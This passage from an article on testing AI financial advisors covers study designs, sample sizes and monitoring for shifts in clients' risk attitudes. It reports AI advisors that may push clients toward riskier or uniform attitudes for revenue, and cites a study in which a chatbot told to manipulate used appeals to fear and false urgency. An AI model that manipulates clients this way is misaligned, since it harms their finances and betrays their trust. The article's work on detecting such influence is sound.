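Random assignment makes the error unrelated to *assigned*, apart from chance differences, so *c* measures the advisor's effect. In a test of several versions, each version other than the reference has its own term and its own *c*, which measures its effect relative to the reference.

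*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* examines a weakness of comparing the average change in each group. If the group that starts at once happens to begin 0.5 points below the other, regression to the mean will close about 0.2 points of the gap. A comparison of changes would count those 0.2 points as drift, while the regression adjusts for them.

The 28-day study in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* used a regression of this kind. Across all participants, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25% to 32%. This overall change combined a rise of about 12 points among people assigned to personal conversations and a fall of 1 point among those assigned to other topics. The two groups started at 32% and 20%, so adjusting for the baseline mattered.

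That gap may exist partly because the researchers analyzed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding many for missed surveys or low use of the chatbot. If a version of a financial advisor drives nervous clients away, removing them from the analysis undoes the benefit of random assignment. Analysts should survey everyone, including clients who have stopped using the advisor, and compare them by the group to which they were randomly assigned.

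An advisor may be harmful even if the average drift is zero. If it makes cautious clients a point bolder and bold clients a point more cautious, *c* would be near zero even though the advisor is pulling everyone toward the same attitude. Adding the term *d* × *assigned* × (*baseline* − average baseline) to the equation would reveal this as a negative *d*. The same method can show whether drift differs by age, sex or financial knowledge. Analysts should choose the groups in advance, because 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average.

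If a firm earns more from stock funds than from cash, an outside analyst can check whether the versions of its advisor that bring in the most revenue per client also make clients most willing to take risks. That pattern would be a good reason to examine how those versions persuade people, though it wouldn't prove bad intent.

### When clients can't go without advice

A short wait often costs little. On the earlier figures, a saver with a γ of 4 loses about $460 a year by holding 4% in stocks instead of 39%, so waiting three months costs about $115. Waiting is riskier for the near-retiree, because a crash could come during those three months. A firm that knows a client is in this position should warn them immediately and leave them out of the delayed group.

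If no client can reasonably wait for advice, the firm can advise everyone and vary only the version. Choi and colleagues did this in their pension experiment, and their 37% estimate was almost the same whether they compared changes or adjusted for the first portfolio. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a five-day study of relationship advice in which everyone had a chatbot, but only some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations. The researchers told participants afterward which version they had used and let them ask for their data to be deleted, which would be sensible for financial clients too.

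Every version of the advisor in such a test has to meet suitability rules, so a firm can't use a deliberately reckless one. One version should give facts about the market and the client's account but no recommendation. Measuring drift relative to that version is probably the closest substitute for a comparison with no advisor.

Withholding only some advice would reveal little about drift, because a client who gets advice on most decisions is still under the advisor's influence. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an AI advised one group on all eight financial tasks and another on only six, so the second group sometimes missed correct advice. This design can show how withholding some advice affects people's trust in the rest.

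A firm can also invite a random half of potential clients to start early while leaving everyone free to join at any time, but this method needs far more people. If the invitation raises the share who use the advisor from 40% to 70%, a drift of 0.3 points among the extra users produces a difference of only 0.09 points between the two halves.

### How many clients a firm would need

*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the standard formula for a study that adjusts for the baseline:

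**clients per group = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ δ²**

Here σ is the standard deviation of ratings, ρ is the correlation between the baseline and the later rating, and δ is the drift the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no drift. The 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a drift of size δ, to 80%.

For a comparison of changes, 2(1 − ρ) replaces 1 − ρ². That is always larger when ρ is below 1, because 1 − ρ² equals (1 − ρ)(1 + ρ) and 1 + ρ is less than 2. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points and ρ = 0.57, the numbers are:

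| Average drift to detect | Clients per group, comparing changes | Clients per group, adjusting for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8,440 | 6,620 |
| 0.3 points | 940 | 735 |
| 0.5 points | 340 | 265 |
| 1 point | 85 | 67 |

Asking every client twice before the advice starts and averaging the two answers would reduce the number needed per group from 735 to about 640. With only one answer per client, a firm would have to enroll more than 735 to allow for dropouts. Of the people Kirk and colleagues assigned to four weeks of conversations, 89% completed the study, and at that rate the firm would need to enroll about 825 clients per group. If it could use only 39% of those it enrolled, as in the 28-day study, it would need about 1,900.

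Comparing subgroups requires many more clients. A firm would need about four times as many, or nearly 3,000 per group, to detect a 0.3-point difference in drift between men and women. The invitation design needs about 8,200 per group to detect its 0.09-point difference. Large firms have enough clients for any of these studies, but a small advisor might have to pool its data with others.

Even a drift of 0.3 points affects portfolios. In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, language models recommended 5 to 8 percentage points more in stocks for each extra point on the 0–10 rating. An extra 0.3 points would therefore raise the recommended share by about 2 percentage points, which is $1,200 for the saver and $1.2 billion across a million such clients.

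### Judging a single client

A firm might prefer to watch each client and investigate whenever a rating jumps. Clinicians use a similar method to decide whether a patient has really changed. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, explains that a change counts as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times as large as the typical change that measurement error produces. For the risk rating, the calculation is:

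**smallest reliable change = 1.96 × σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ)) = 1.96 × 2.5 × √0.86 = 4.5 points**

Clients give whole numbers, so a rating would have to move by at least 5 points on a 10-point scale before the change could be detected. By then, the recommended share in stocks could have changed by 25 to 40 percentage points. If a client's attitude really rose by 3 points, comparing two single ratings would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

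Averaging the answers to three equally good questions would raise the reliability from 0.57 to 0.80. This would lower the threshold to about 3.1 points if the standard deviation stayed at 2.5, but averages vary less than single answers, so the threshold would fall to about 2.6. These figures treat every change over six months as noise. If some of the changes in the Basel–Berlin study were real, the true thresholds are lower.

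Even a reliable change doesn't show that the advisor caused it, since the client may have retired or inherited money. Automatic alerts with a 95% threshold would also flag about 500 clients by chance in a firm with 10,000 clients whose attitudes hadn't changed. Drift is easier to detect in groups than in individuals. A study of about 1,500 clients could detect an average drift of 0.3 points but would usually miss a 3-point change in any one client. When one client's answer changes that much, the advisor learns more by asking why than by running a statistical test.

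### Simulated clients

A firm can test a new version of its advisor on simulated clients before any real person uses it. The simulated clients need to remember earlier conversations, because one-reply tests on fictional profiles, like the one Ross and Lo ran, can't show whether a client changes.

*ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built simulated investors of this kind. The 27 types differed in risk profile, financial knowledge and wealth. Each went through the Chinese fund market from 2021 to 2026 both with and without an advisor, which is impossible with a real person. Language models tracked each investor's trust and perceived risk, and periodically updated slower-changing traits such as risk aversion. The published scores cover investment results, benefits to the business and the quality of the advice, but a firm could use the same records to track drift.

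Gong and colleagues tuned their simulation to match the trading patterns of 7,199 real users, and it scored 0.88 out of 1 for realism. But trading records don't include users' risk aversion, so they couldn't check the simulated changes in risk aversion against real data. If a simulated saver becomes bolder, that may reflect the simulation's rules more than the effect the advisor would have on real people. They say their method doesn't replace tests with real investors. It is most useful for finding versions of an advisor that deserve a closer look.

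### Reviewing transcripts

Reviewers or another language model can search an advisor's conversations for pressure. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In its finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then either talked to a chatbot that favored one fund or read cards that favored one. The chatbot changed people's choices more than the cards did.

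The researchers counted tactics only in conversations about public policy. When they told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30% of its responses contained at least one, compared with 9% when they gave it only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, so obvious pressure in a transcript may be a poor guide to how many clients the advisor changes. The model also used more of these tactics with simulated people than with real ones, which is another reason to be careful with simulated clients.

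A single transcript may not reveal that an advisor questions caution more often than boldness, or the reverse. Reviewers should therefore compare how often it questions each, using cautious and bold clients whose answers are equally unsuited to their circumstances. Even this comparison doesn't show whether the clients' attitudes changed.

### Comparing inferred and stated attitudes

Some advisors estimate γ from a client's choices. A widening gap between this estimate and the client's answers to an outside survey about risk suggests that the advisor is mistaking its own influence for the client's preference. In the earlier example, the survey would reveal the advisor's mistake about the steady saver but not the drift in the adaptable saver, whose choices and stated attitude changed together.

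A gap can also appear for reasons unrelated to the advisor, such as an old portfolio that the client never got around to changing. Different measures of risk tolerance agree so poorly that a gap for one client is weak evidence. A gap that grows among clients using one version of the advisor but not another is much better evidence that the advisor caused it.

### Who already does this

No regulator, robo-advisor or AI company appears to have published a study that uses the whole design for financial risk tolerance. Several have used parts of it:

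| Study | What chance decided | Comparison without the full treatment | Length | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Which of five chatbot versions people used | A separate group that used a chatbot once | Four weeks | Engagement and attachment |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | The topic of daily conversations | None, but one group avoided personal topics | 28 days | Preference for confiding in AI or people |
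| Akbulut and colleagues | Chatbot or printed arguments | People who read cards | One session | Choice of fund |
| Choi and colleagues | An aggressive or conservative recommendation | None | One session | Pension portfolio |
| Yan and colleagues | The order of answers on a form | None | About five months | Risk score and purchases |

Public bodies and AI companies are already involved in this research. The UK government's AI Security Institute took part in the four-week study with the University of Oxford, and OpenAI collaborated on the 28-day study. Google DeepMind published some of its manipulation results when it released Gemini 3 Pro. The British and Ontario regulators have run randomized experiments on investing apps, but those experiments measured trading.

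Research on financial chatbots still relies mostly on short sessions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), for example, tested personalized arguments about investments in conversations of up to ten minutes and measured an immediate, hypothetical decision. The paper notes that repeated exposure could help people recognize and resist personalization, so the long-run effect might be smaller.

The Chinese robo-advisor may be best placed to run the full design. It has already assigned thousands of real clients by account number, and it asks existing clients to retake its risk questionnaire about every two years. To measure drift, it would have to vary the advice instead of the form, survey clients more often, and have someone else ask the questions.
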